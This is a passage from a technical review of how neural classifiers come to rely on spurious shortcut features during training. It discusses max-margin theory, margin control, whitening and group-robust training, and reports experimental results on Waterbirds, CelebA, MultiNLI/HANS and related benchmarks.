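where *w*_c is the core weight and *w*_s the shortcut's weight. Half the difference between the two lines is *w*_s, and it levels off at ½ log 9, or about 1.10, where the pushes from majority and minority examples cancel out. Half the sum is *w*_c, which soon grows like log(0.6*t*) and never stops.

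The ratio of the shortcut's weight to the core weight starts at 0.8 and falls to about 0.17 at *t* = 1,000 and about 0.08 at *t* = 1,000,000, so the last thousandfold increase in training time only roughly halves it. This classifier never gets a minority example wrong, but the falling ratio still makes it more robust to misleading backgrounds. To flip its decision, a misleading background would have to be about six times as strong as the backgrounds in training at *t* = 1,000, and about twelve times as strong at *t* = 1,000,000.

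Swapping the background changes the score by about 2.2 at both times, so the model's reliance on the background, measured in raw scores, has stopped growing. The background matters less only because the core feature now contributes much more to the score.

### Geometric and statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues proved theorems about these two patterns for easy tasks, in which a linear rule based on the core feature always gives the right answer. They found two separate causes of reliance on a shortcut.

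They call one of them *geometric skew*. Let ‖**w**_all‖ be the smallest norm with which a classifier that uses only core features can give every training example a margin of at least 1, and let ‖**w**_min‖ be the same quantity for the minority examples alone. Nagarajan and colleagues measured such norms for handwritten digits and small photographs and found that they grow with the number of examples. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more rare, difficult cases, but they don't try to prove that the norms must grow. Because the minority has far fewer examples than the full training set, ‖**w**_min‖ is much smaller than ‖**w**_all‖ when the norms grow this way.

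That leaves two ways to fit the data. A classifier can use core features for everything, at a cost of ‖**w**_all‖, or it can use the shortcut for the majority and only as much of the core features as the minority needs. The second way needs a smaller norm if the ratio κ = ‖**w**_min‖ / ‖**w**_all‖ is small. For a shortcut with values of ±1, and leaving out some small correction terms, the shortcut's weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

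1 − 2√κ ≤ *w*_s ≤ 1/κ − 1

If κ is 0.01, the background weight is at least 0.8. Swapping the background then lowers the margin by at least 1.6, which flips the decision on an example whose margin was 1. If κ is 0.9, the background weight is at most 0.11, and the same swap lowers the margin by at most 0.22. In the invented example with the close-ups, κ is 0.1, because the minority needs a core weight of only 0.1 and the majority needs 1.

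*Statistical skew* remains when there is no geometric skew, meaning that the core features are distributed in the same way among majority and minority examples. The max-margin classifier then ignores the shortcut, but a classifier that trains for a finite time does not. Up to constant factors, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core features' contribution lies between

log[(1 + *p*) / (1 + √(*p*(1 − *p*)))] / log *t*  and  log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] / log *t*

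where *p* is the share of majority examples. Both bounds are zero when *p* is 0.5, since the shortcut then has no relation to the label. Going from 90% to 99% majority examples roughly doubles the upper bound, and offsetting that takes roughly the square of the training time. The first few updates cause the problem. They move the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2*p* − 1, while the loss is still high and every example pushes hard. The later updates that could correct this are tiny.

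The two skews are hard to separate in a neural network because ordinary data have both. To do so, Nagarajan and colleagues made a control set in which every image appeared twice, once with a shortcut that matched its label and once with a shortcut that didn't. They made a comparison set by duplicating the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the max-margin classifier is the same for both sets. Networks trained on the ten-to-one set were still more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut. This happened both with digits with an added channel that was all on or all off and with small photographs with a coloured line.

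Geometric skew is a property of the max-margin classifier, which a model approaches as training continues, whereas statistical skew is left over from the first updates and slowly fades. A collection of cow photographs probably has both. Reliance on the background will grow late in training only if the early classifier relied on it less than the max-margin classifier does. Networks tend to learn easy features first, so many of them probably start out relying on the background more than the max-margin classifier does. In those cases, the drift toward that classifier gives no reason to expect further growth.

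### Memorising the minority through noise

Neither worked example contains noise, but real photographs contain many details unrelated to the label. A classifier can use these details to memorise the minority examples.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this with a linear task in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each example has 300 inputs. One is the core feature, which always equals the label (+1 or −1). Another is the shortcut, which is ten times as large as the core feature and has the same sign as the label in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 are random noise. The researchers trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others in which the shortcut matched the label's sign only 10% of the time.

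The model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, which is worse than guessing. It still did no better than chance after 50,000 epochs, when the training loss was around one billionth. Its accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% on the rest. The training loss had fallen almost to zero even on the minority of training examples where the shortcut didn't match the label, so the model must have fitted those examples in a way that didn't transfer to new ones.

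The classifier used the noise inputs to fit the minority examples. If it adds one minority example's noise values, multiplied by that example's label, to its weights on the noise inputs, the example's margin rises by the sum of 298 squared random numbers, which is about 298. The margin of any other example changes by a sum of 298 products that are as often negative as positive, typically about 17 in either direction. A small multiple of these weights can therefore correct the one example while hardly affecting the rest. When the classifier does this for all of the roughly 100 minority examples, the side effects add up, but they grow only with the square root of the number of noise inputs, while the benefit grows in proportion to that number.

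Puli and colleagues proved that if fewer than a tenth of the examples are in the minority, there are enough inputs relative to the size of the minority, and the shortcut is large enough, then with high probability the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin classifier's score than the core feature does. The classifier is then wrong at least half the time on new minority examples. Earlier explanations often relied on the model having more weights than training examples, but this result doesn't require that. However, the proof requires more than five million times as many inputs as minority examples, so it doesn't cover their own experiment with 300 inputs, and the evidence for tasks of that size comes from the experiment.

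The geometric-skew theorem proves only that the shortcut gets some weight. In one example, that weight is positive and the classifier still gets every test example right. To cause errors, the shortcut has to outweigh the core feature, and noise makes that possible because the classifier can use it to fit the minority examples.

The accuracy curves in this experiment show that the shortcut persists, but not that it grows. Test accuracy was low and did not recover, rather than starting high and then falling. The set-up makes low accuracy likely from the first step. By the same arithmetic as for the cow photographs, an input ten times as large lets the shortcut contribute 80 times as much to the score as the core feature after one step of plain gradient descent. A classifier like that follows the shortcut almost everywhere and would get only about 10% of the test examples right, so stopping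 early would not have helped this model.

### Controlling the margin

In the linear task, the classifier's margins show whether it uses the shortcut. Ignoring noise, the margin is *w*_c + 10*w*_s on a majority example and *w*_c − 10*w*_s on a minority example, so the two are equal only if the shortcut's weight, *w*_s, is zero. Puli and colleagues proved that, when there are fewer inputs than training examples, the only linear classifier with the same positive margin on every example is the one that uses only the core feature.

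They therefore changed the loss so that it rises again once a margin gets too large, and called the approach *margin control*. The simplest of their four versions is

log(1 + e^−*m*) + λ*m*²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the penalty on large scores that Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed against gradient starvation. Puli and colleagues show that the linear task violates an assumption of the starvation theory, and the penalty works there anyway, so they prefer the explanation by equal margins. With margin control, the linear model reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 epochs.

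An ordinary penalty on large weights was much less effective. In a version of the task with 800 inputs, the best setting reached about 50% test accuracy, and stronger penalties lowered it. Because the shortcut's input is so large, even a small weight on it has a large effect on the output, so a tight limit on the weights favours the shortcut even more.

Puli and colleagues tried margin control on three common benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs, for standard training and for the simple penalty. For the first two rows, they chose the settings and the checkpoint using group labels in the validation data. For the last two, they used only the class labels, since a developer who doesn't know about a shortcut can't label the groups.

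| Method | Blond hair in portraits | Water birds and land birds | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, groups known | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Penalty, groups known | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Standard, groups unknown | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Penalty, groups unknown | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

The gains are between 7 and 13 percentage points, and much error remains. On the portraits, a better learning rate and weight penalty improved standard training by more than 20 points, and the best checkpoint came from epoch 13. Puli and colleagues suggest that large steps keep the margins from growing, which would fit the robustness reported in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025).

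Another remedy changes the inputs instead of the loss. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that the max-margin classifier has the smallest possible norm. The more a pattern in the data varies, the less it adds to the norm when the classifier uses it to a given extent. A pattern with variance λ_k adds to the squared norm in proportion to 1/λ_k, so a background with a variance of 9 adds a ninth as much as a shape with a variance of 1 used to the same extent. *Whitening* rescales the data so that every pattern has the same variance and no two are correlated, which removes the advantage of high-variance patterns.

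Whitening the data, like controlling margins, avoids margins that are larger than necessary. Among classifiers whose margins are all at least 1, the max-margin classifier on whitened data has the smallest sum of squared margins. In simulations with 1,000 examples and a shortcut five times as large as the core feature, Holstege and colleagues found that standard training failed once there were enough noise inputs to fit the minority. With whitening, worst-group accuracy was almost perfect as long as there were fewer noise inputs than examples.

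Holstege and colleagues also tested whitening on *linear probes*, which are linear classifiers trained on the internal activations of a finished network. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on the bird photographs. It brought no significant gain on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the shortcut is the presence of a negation word. Whitening helps only where the shortcut varies more than the intended pattern, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature. They also suggest that a classifier may need those words to do the task.

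### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The theory applies most directly to a linear probe, whose inputs are fixed. If a linear rule can separate the classes, unpenalised training drifts towards the max-margin classifier. Soudry and colleagues could extend this exact result to a deep network only if a single layer is training and the hidden neurons have stopped switching on and off. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended it to networks of any depth, but only linear ones. The paper also showed that the result fails for losses that shrink much more slowly than an exponential as the margin grows.

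The theory is less informative for ordinary deep networks. There is evidence that gradient descent still favours a large margin relative to the norm of all the parameters, but many different networks can be equally good by that standard, and they might differ in whether they rely on the shortcut. Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network also keeps changing the features it computes, so the geometry of the data changes during training.

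The optimiser may matter too. Most developers use Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter separately. In a small example by Soudry and colleagues, Adam did not reach the max-margin classifier even after two million epochs, while plain gradient descent moved towards it. Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam similarly tends towards large margins, so the two optimisers may differ only in degree.

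The drift can't be the only source of shortcut reliance, since Lim and colleagues also found this reliance when they penalized large margins and when they used a squared-error loss. The weights don't grow endlessly in either case.

Experiments have found similar failures in nonlinear networks. Puli and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units on 3,000 examples from a 100-input version of their task. Its test accuracy was still below 50% after 40,000 epochs, but margin control raised it to 100%. Nagarajan and colleagues drew coloured lines on small photographs so that the colour matched the class in half of them. A standard image network trained on these photographs lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy when the colours no longer matched the classes in the same way. They also found that networks' parameters had to move further from their starting values to fit more examples,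 as expected from geometric skew.

Those tests don't show whether a deep network comes to rely more on a shortcut after it has fitted its training data. The failure of Puli and colleagues' network persisted, as it did in their linear model, and Nagarajan and colleagues compared networks only at the end of training. The example with the close-ups proves that reliance can grow late, but only for a linear classifier and a dataset made for the purpose.

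## What happens to image and text classifiers as training goes on?

To find out whether ordinary networks rely more on a shortcut as training continues, researchers have to test the same kind of model at several points in training. Reliance increased in some of these tests and decreased in others, and in one case both results came from the same photographs.

### Two training methods, opposite trends

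Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used three datasets in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so that about 95% of the training birds appear in front of their usual scenery. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, where the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training portraits show blond men. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model has to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which often accompanies a contradiction.

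Where standard training minimises the average loss, *group-robust training*, or group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max_g *L*_g(θ)

Here *L*_g is the average loss on group *g*, and each group is one combination of label and shortcut, such as water birds on land. The algorithm keeps a weight *q*_g for every group. When it draws an example from group *g* with loss ℓ, it updates

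*q*_g ← *q*_g × e^(η_q ℓ)

where η_q is a step size. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and multiplies the usual gradient step by *q*_g. Suppose η_q is 0.01 and one group's loss stays at 2 while another's stays at 0.1. If the two groups start with equal weights, the first will have almost seven times the weight of the second after 100 updates each.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with both methods. They stopped some runs after one epoch for the image models and three for the text model, and trained others for 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the training and test data.

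| Dataset and method | Stopped early: training / test | Trained to convergence: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 7.1% / 6.7% | 100.0% / 60.0% |
| Waterbirds, group-robust | 74.2% / 86.0% | 100.0% / 76.9% |
| CelebA, standard | 14.2% / 25.0% | 99.9% / 41.1% |
| CelebA, group-robust | 85.1% / 88.3% | 100.0% / 41.1% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 78.6% / 66.0% | 99.9% / 65.7% |
| MultiNLI, group-robust | 83.3% / 77.7% | 99.0% / 66.4% |

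On Waterbirds, longer training helped the standard model a lot but hurt the group-robust model. On CelebA, the group-robust model lost 47 percentage points and finished with the same score as the standard model.

The training accuracies explain most of this. Once a network gets nearly every training example right and every group's loss is close to zero, it satisfies both objectives equally well. The group weights hardly change any more, and the gradient they multiply has almost vanished. The two methods differ only before that point. After one epoch on Waterbirds, the standard model still got 93% of its worst training group wrong, so it could improve a lot by learning those examples, even if it learned them badly. The group-robust model had already learned something about the minority that carried over to new pictures. Consistent with memorisation, further training raised its accuracy on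 the minority examples it had seen and lowered its accuracy on new ones.

If early stopping helps by preventing a perfect fit to the training data, anything else that prevents one should have the same effect. Sagawa and colleagues tried a penalty on large weights that was up to ten thousand times stronger than usual. With it, group-robust training reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Standard training with the strong penalty reached only 21.3% and 37.8%, because a model that minimises average loss but can't fit every example gets the minority groups wrong first.

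Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, limited memorisation in another way. They first trained the network on portraits of blond men more often, which had little effect on its accuracy on new ones. Then they added differentially private training, which caps each example's gradient and adds random noise so that no single portrait can change the model much. The gap between training and test accuracy became small, and the extra exposure now improved accuracy on new portraits of blond men.

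Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applied a fixed disturbance to the training inputs of a fully trained network. Predictions flipped far more often on minority examples than on majority ones, even though the two groups no longer differed in loss. Kumar attributes this to the network using one shared rule for the majority but fitting each minority example separately. Rebalancing the training data with the examples identified by this test raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%.

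The group-robust model's decline on CelebA is ambiguous evidence of a growing shortcut. Its average test accuracy rose from 91.8% to 94.7% while its worst-group accuracy fell, so the gap between them grew from 3.5 to 53.6 points. A general loss of ability would not produce that pattern. But only about 15% of the portraits show blond hair, and a model that defaults to "not blond" in unclear cases will misclassify blond men without using gender at all. Waterbirds, where the gap grew from about 7 to about 20 points, gives cleaner evidence because the researchers chose the backgrounds themselves.

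Early stopping does little on its own. When Sagawa and colleagues picked the best epoch and penalty for each method, standard training reached only 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group-robust training. Sampling every group equally often, a simpler method, came fairly close on these two image datasets, with 88.0% and 83.3%. On MultiNLI, it reached 64.8%, slightly below standard training and well below group-robust training at 77.7%.

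Group-robust training requires a group label for every training example, so someone has to suspect the shortcut in advance. The labels can be imperfect, though. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was still 78.9%.

### A collapse caused by balancing the classes

Developers who can't label groups often balance the classes instead, for example by showing the model blond and non-blond portraits equally often. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) noticed that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, fell as training went on. Repair methods that look for minority examples among an early model's errors assume that it rises.

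LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, traced the fall to class balancing. They compared several balancing methods, training without early stopping and, on CelebA, for about three times as many steps as usual. When they either sampled the rarer class more often or gave it more weight in the loss, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training on CelebA and CivilComments, and the models ended up no better than models trained without balancing.

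LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfit the few examples repeated most often in training. CelebA has 5.7 times as many non-blond portraits as blond ones, so with balanced sampling each blond portrait appears 5.7 times as often as each non-blond one. A long training run therefore repeats the same 1,387 portraits of blond men many times.

This explanation fits the portraits better than the comments. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar identify toxic comments that mention an identity, such as a religion, as the worst group in CivilComments. These are not the rarest examples in their class, since the training set contains more of them (17,784) than toxic comments that mention no identity (12,731).

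A third way of balancing is to discard data from the larger class. This gave the best result on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% at the end of training. It did badly on Waterbirds because it also discarded about 70% of the 184 land birds on water. Discarding data changes which examples the model trains on as well as how often it repeats them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

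Drift towards the max-margin classifier could also cause a late decline. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) checked for this drift in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by retraining only a network's last layer, a linear classifier, without a weight penalty. The layer approached the max-margin classifier extremely slowly, and its smallest margin correlated poorly with accuracy on the groups. The drift is therefore probably too slow to cause a collapse within 20 epochs on these benchmarks.

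### Two shortcuts in the same text data

MultiNLI contains a second shortcut. When the two sentences in a pair share most of their words, the second usually follows from the first. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, on MultiNLI for 20 epochs and tested it after each epoch on HANS, a set of sentence pairs for which this rule fails. For example, if the actors who advised a manager saw some tourists, it does not follow that the manager saw the tourists.

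Accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs levelled off around the third epoch, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The selected models averaged 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work that fine-tuned the same model for fewer epochs. The loss on the training examples that contradict the shortcut took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero.

Sagawa and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, using about half as many examples. Their standard model's worst-group accuracy was practically the same after 3 epochs (66.0%) as after 20 (65.7%). Under nearly the same training, then, the reliance on word overlap weakened while the weakness associated with negation words persisted. We can't predict what happens to a shortcut from the length of training alone, and how one shortcut changes during training may be a poor guide to how another changes in the same model.

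### A shortcut that arrives late

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, studied a different situation, in which the shortcut becomes useful only partway through training. They laid a texture over each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In early training, the texture matched the object's class at a rate they could set. With ten classes, a rate of 10% makes the texture uninformative. They then fine-tuned the networks for up to 48 epochs on images whose texture predicted the class very reliably.

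Each image in the conflict test combined an object with the texture of another class. The table shows how often the networks named the object and how often they named the texture's class, averaged over two kinds of network and three runs of each.

| Match rate in early training | Before fine-tuning: object / texture | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% / 6.8% | 4.7% / 82.7% | 0.0% / 100.0% |
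| 50% | 15.4% / 55.8% | 0.6% / 98.1% | 0.0% / 100.0% |
| 75% | 8.8% / 74.7% | 0.2% / 99.4% | 0.0% / 100.0% |
| 100% | 0.0% / 100.0% | 0.0% / 100.0% | 0.0% / 100.0% |

The top row shows the most complete shift to a shortcut in any of these experiments. But its biggest change, in the first epoch, coincides with a change of data. Texture had just become a reliable cue, so that jump isn't an effect of longer training alone. Between the first and last epochs of fine-tuning, the data stayed the same and texture choice still rose from 82.7% to 100%. That rise comes from further training, although the networks may not have finished fitting the new images after one epoch. Fully separating the two causes would require training another copy for 48 more epochs on the uninformative textures.

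The networks were also weak to begin with, recognising the object in fewer than a third of the conflict images even with uninformative textures. In another of the team's experiments, on textured handwritten digits, early training on a weakly informative texture (a match rate of 25%) gave longer-lasting protection. After one epoch of fine-tuning on data biased towards the texture, a small convolutional network still got 63.3% of the conflict digits right, and a small attention-based one got 95.4%.

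Blurring or otherwise degrading the early images did not help as long as the texture still predicted the class. Park and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep a shortcut unreliable throughout fine-tuning, because protection gained early in training can disappear quickly.

In the bottom row, the shortcut is perfect from the beginning. The networks rely on it completely before fine-tuning starts, so more training can't increase that reliance. *SpurBreast* (2025) describes a medical case of this kind, in which classifiers were trained on breast MRI scans where the scanner's magnetic field strength or the image's vertical alignment correlated with the diagnosis. Validation accuracy reached about 100% within the first few epochs, while accuracy on test scans without that correlation stayed at about 50%, so no checkpoint from those runs would have been worth keeping. Shortcuts based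 on ethnicity or menopause status did less damage, and test accuracy stayed above 70%.

### Predicting the split from training statistics

Some networks learn the core feature first and switch to the shortcut later, even though the data stays the same. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained many tiny networks to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In the training images, one coloured pixel in the top left corner always revealed the answer. The test images showed the same kind of digits without the pixel.

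In many runs the two accuracies rose together for hundreds or thousands of steps and then diverged. In the convolutional networks, accuracy on the clean digits often collapsed late in training, so these networks had learned to recognise digits and then stopped doing so. They probably didn't learn the shortcut first, as networks do with large backgrounds, because a single pixel is a very small part of the input. A network with only four units in its hidden layer may also have little capacity to keep both rules.

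Other runs had different results, although only the random starting point and the order of the examples had changed. Some split almost at once, some never learned the task, and some did not split within the 12,000 training steps.

Monin then tried to predict the split without using the clean images. A split starts when the two accuracies differ by more than 5 percentage points and still do in at least 81 of the next 90 steps. At each step, a logistic regression predicts whether a split will start within the next 200 steps. It uses nine measurements from training, including the loss, the size of the gradient and the network's average confidence. Each measurement is given as its current value and its mean, spread and slope over the last 100 steps, which makes 36 inputs in total.

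The main test used equal numbers of moments shortly before a split and moments well before one, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the predictor's accuracy on convolutional networks not used to train it, and on a network without convolutions, to which Monin applied it unchanged.

| Information used | Convolutional networks | Other network type |
|---|---|---|
| Training step only | 50% | 50% |
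| All nine measurements | 74% | 58% |
| Confidence and entropy only | 66% | 65% |
| Parameters and gradients only | 65% | 38% |

The number of training steps was useless because runs split at very different times. Recent history mattered most, and the predictor was right 63% of the time when it used only the current value of each measurement. Gradient and parameter sizes misled the predictor on the other type of network, probably because they depend on the network's design. Confidence and entropy (how spread out the predicted probabilities are) mean the same thing in both types.

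These figures cover only the runs Monin kept, which reached 75% accuracy on the training distribution and then split after at least 500 steps. They therefore don't show how well the predictor works on networks that relied on the pixel almost from the start, and a developer would not know in advance which kind of run was under way.

Monin counted false warnings in the runs that never split, 84 in the main batch and 16 in two repeat batches. The predictor gave a false warning at about 3% of the steps when it used all 36 numbers, compared with 75% to 82% when it used only current values. Even 3% would mean false warnings at about 350 steps in a full run, so a usable alarm would need a stricter rule. All the selected runs of the other network type split, so the false-warning rate for that type is unknown. The shortcut was also perfect, and Monin leaves open whether the signal would persist with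 a less reliable one.

### Robustness gained and lost in fine-tuning

Large pretrained image models show a milder decline that involves no known shortcut. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured *effective robustness*, which compares a model with others that are equally good on ordinary test data:

effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − the accuracy expected from in-distribution accuracy

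The expected value comes from a line fitted to many standard models. For example, a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, should get about 63% on ImageNetV2, a later test set that other researchers collected by the same procedure. If it gets 66%, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points.

Andreassen and colleagues tested models after every epoch of fine-tuning. Effective robustness rose until the middle of fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, although some remained on two test sets that differ more from ImageNet. Networks trained from scratch never had significant effective robustness.

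Accuracy on ImageNetV2 kept rising throughout training. The models lost only their advantage over other models with the same ImageNet accuracy, so stopping when that advantage peaked would have resulted in lower accuracy on both test sets. The measurements also don't show reliance on any particular pattern. When its advantage peaked, the best model correctly classified 237 images that all the standard models got wrong. The researchers looked through all 237 and found nothing the images had in common.

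Forgetting alone doesn't seem to explain the loss of effective robustness during fine-tuning. In one test, fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 cut a network's ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures back into the training kept that accuracy at 63% but didn't help the network retain effective robustness. Changing the order of easy and hard examples didn't prevent the loss either.

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged the parameters of a model from before and after fine-tuning. This raised average accuracy on five shifted datasets from 68.6% to 77.4%, and ImageNet accuracy from 86.2% to 87.1%. Fine-tuning alone had therefore reduced robustness more than was necessary to reach the same accuracy.

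*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) also tracked out-of-distribution accuracy during fine-tuning. It found that this accuracy changed less than the model's resistance to adversarial inputs, which are images deliberately altered to fool the model. Full fine-tuning reached 73% accuracy on the shifted images, while training only the last layer reached 61%.

### Where the curves agree and differ

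Ordinary test accuracy did not indicate whether models were relying more or less on surface patterns in any of these experiments. It rose or held steady as reliance on word overlap weakened, as the group-robust models lost their advantage, and as Monin's networks switched to relying on the pixel.

The clearest declines all began with a model that relied unusually little on the shortcut. Group weights had limited its reliance in one case, uninformative textures in another, and the small size of a single pixel in a third. This fits the linear theory, in which reliance can grow late in training only if the early model relies on the shortcut less than the final model does. The standard models on Waterbirds, by contrast, relied heavily on the shortcut from the start. They misclassified almost every picture in the worst group, so they had little room to get worse.

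The sizes of the declines are hard to compare because the tests differ. The accuracy of a network that relies only on the shortcut falls to 50% in Monin's test, where the pixel is missing and there are two classes, but to 0% in Park and colleagues' test, where the texture points to a wrong class. Effective robustness is a different measure, and it can fall to zero while accuracy improves.

The results also differ on whether more training is harmful, and much of the variation corresponds to differences in training method and data. Monin's networks had no minority examples to correct them, and Park and colleagues changed the data halfway through training. The collapses on CelebA happened when the training method gave extra weight to a small set of examples. In the standard runs by Sagawa and colleagues and by Tu and colleagues, which included minority examples but gave them no extra weight,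 accuracy on the difficult cases stayed level or improved.

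## When does longer training weaken a shortcut?

Further training can weaken a shortcut while a model is still learning the rare examples that contradict it. It can also weaken the shortcut much later, when the model already fits its training data and gradually replaces one solution with another. Accuracy on ordinary data may barely change in either case, so a developer who stops training when that accuracy levels off can miss the improvement.

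### Rare examples take longer to learn

BERT's slow improvement on HANS, the test on which word overlap is misleading, depends on a tiny minority of the training data. Tu and colleagues counted 727 pairs in MultiNLI, out of 393,000, in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. They then removed the pairs with the most word overlap among those in which the second sentence doesn't follow. After they removed 6.4% of the data this way, most pretrained models did no better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

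Extra epochs didn't help every model. Under the same training schedule, a randomly initialized network with BERT's architecture scored 49.9% on HANS, where guessing scores about 50%. RoBERTa-large, which is bigger than standard BERT and pretrained on ten times as much text, reached 77.1%. Pretraining seems to let a model learn a general rule from a few hundred examples.

The number of examples needed also depends on the rule the model has to learn. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing, using data with only 247 pairs that contained the same words but had different meanings. On a test of such pairs, accuracy rose for about ten epochs but reached only 36.1%. Models trained directly on examples from each test quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on the question pairs, even with almost 12,000 examples.

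Later work supports the result on HANS. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten epochs significantly improves its HANS score in every setting tested. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) also finds that models need longer fine-tuning to generalise to HANS, and that the extra training hardly changes the larger models' accuracy on ordinary pairs. But the mix of data still matters. RoBERTa-large did well on both HANS and ordinary pairs after fine-tuning on about a quarter of MultiNLI, chosen for difficulty, but lost its performance on HANS when the researchers added a further 13% of data that favoured the shortcut.

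Comparing single runs can be misleading here. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT for three epochs, changing only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples. All scored about 84% on ordinary pairs but generalised very differently. Tu and colleagues averaged five runs with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain their gain of almost 9 points over earlier work.

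### Large steps and small batches

The learning rate affects how strongly the minority examples influence the model before it has fitted them. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues trained networks at many learning rates until they got every training example right. Accuracy on tests where the shortcut was uninformative generally rose with the learning rate, up to the rate at which training became unstable. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracies across learning rates. The CelebA figures are worst-group accuracies for a pretrained transformer, the design that current language models also use.

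| Task (shortcut) | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (their colour) | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Digits (their colour) | ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Dim digit (brighter digit beside it) | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Photographs (attached digit) | ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA (gender) | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Large steps make a network's scores grow quickly while it still follows the shortcut. Suppose a two-class task has 39 majority examples for every minority example, as in their coloured digits, with margins of +1 for the majority and −1 for the minority. The minority examples then account for about 10% of the total loss. If the scores become five times as large, that share rises to 95%, so the next updates mostly correct the shortcut. With small steps, the network can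 keep the shortcut and memorise the minority examples.

On both digit tasks, Barsbey and colleagues found that the average losses of majority and minority examples were closer together at low learning rates, even though those networks relied more on the shortcut. This contradicts the suggestion by Puli and colleagues that large steps help by keeping margins small and similar.

Longer training could not replace a large learning rate. When Barsbey and colleagues kept training past 100% training accuracy, test accuracy hardly changed at either low or high learning rates. Nearly all the benefit of a large learning rate appeared by step 1,000, and they could then reduce the rate without losing it. In these runs, if the shortcut weakened at all, it did so before the network had fitted the data.

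Batch size has a similar effect. Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, found that small batches reduce reliance on shortcuts, especially with large learning rates. Training on all the data at once (full-batch gradient descent) does not have this benefit and may increase reliance on shortcuts.

A summary of their work, Papernotes' *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, sets out the mechanism. Because training moves in steps of finite size, it behaves approximately as if it were minimising a slightly different loss:

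full batch: *L* + (η/4) ‖∇*L*‖²

small batches: *L* + (η/4*m*) Σ ‖∇*L*_k‖²

Here η is the learning rate, *m* the number of batches and *L*_k the loss on batch *k*. Suppose two batches push a weight by +3 and −1. The full-batch penalty is proportional to the square of the average push, which is 1. The small-batch penalty is proportional to the average of the squared pushes, 9 and 1, which is 5. The difference of 4 is the variance between the batches, so training with small batches penalises solutions where the pushes differ from batch to batch.

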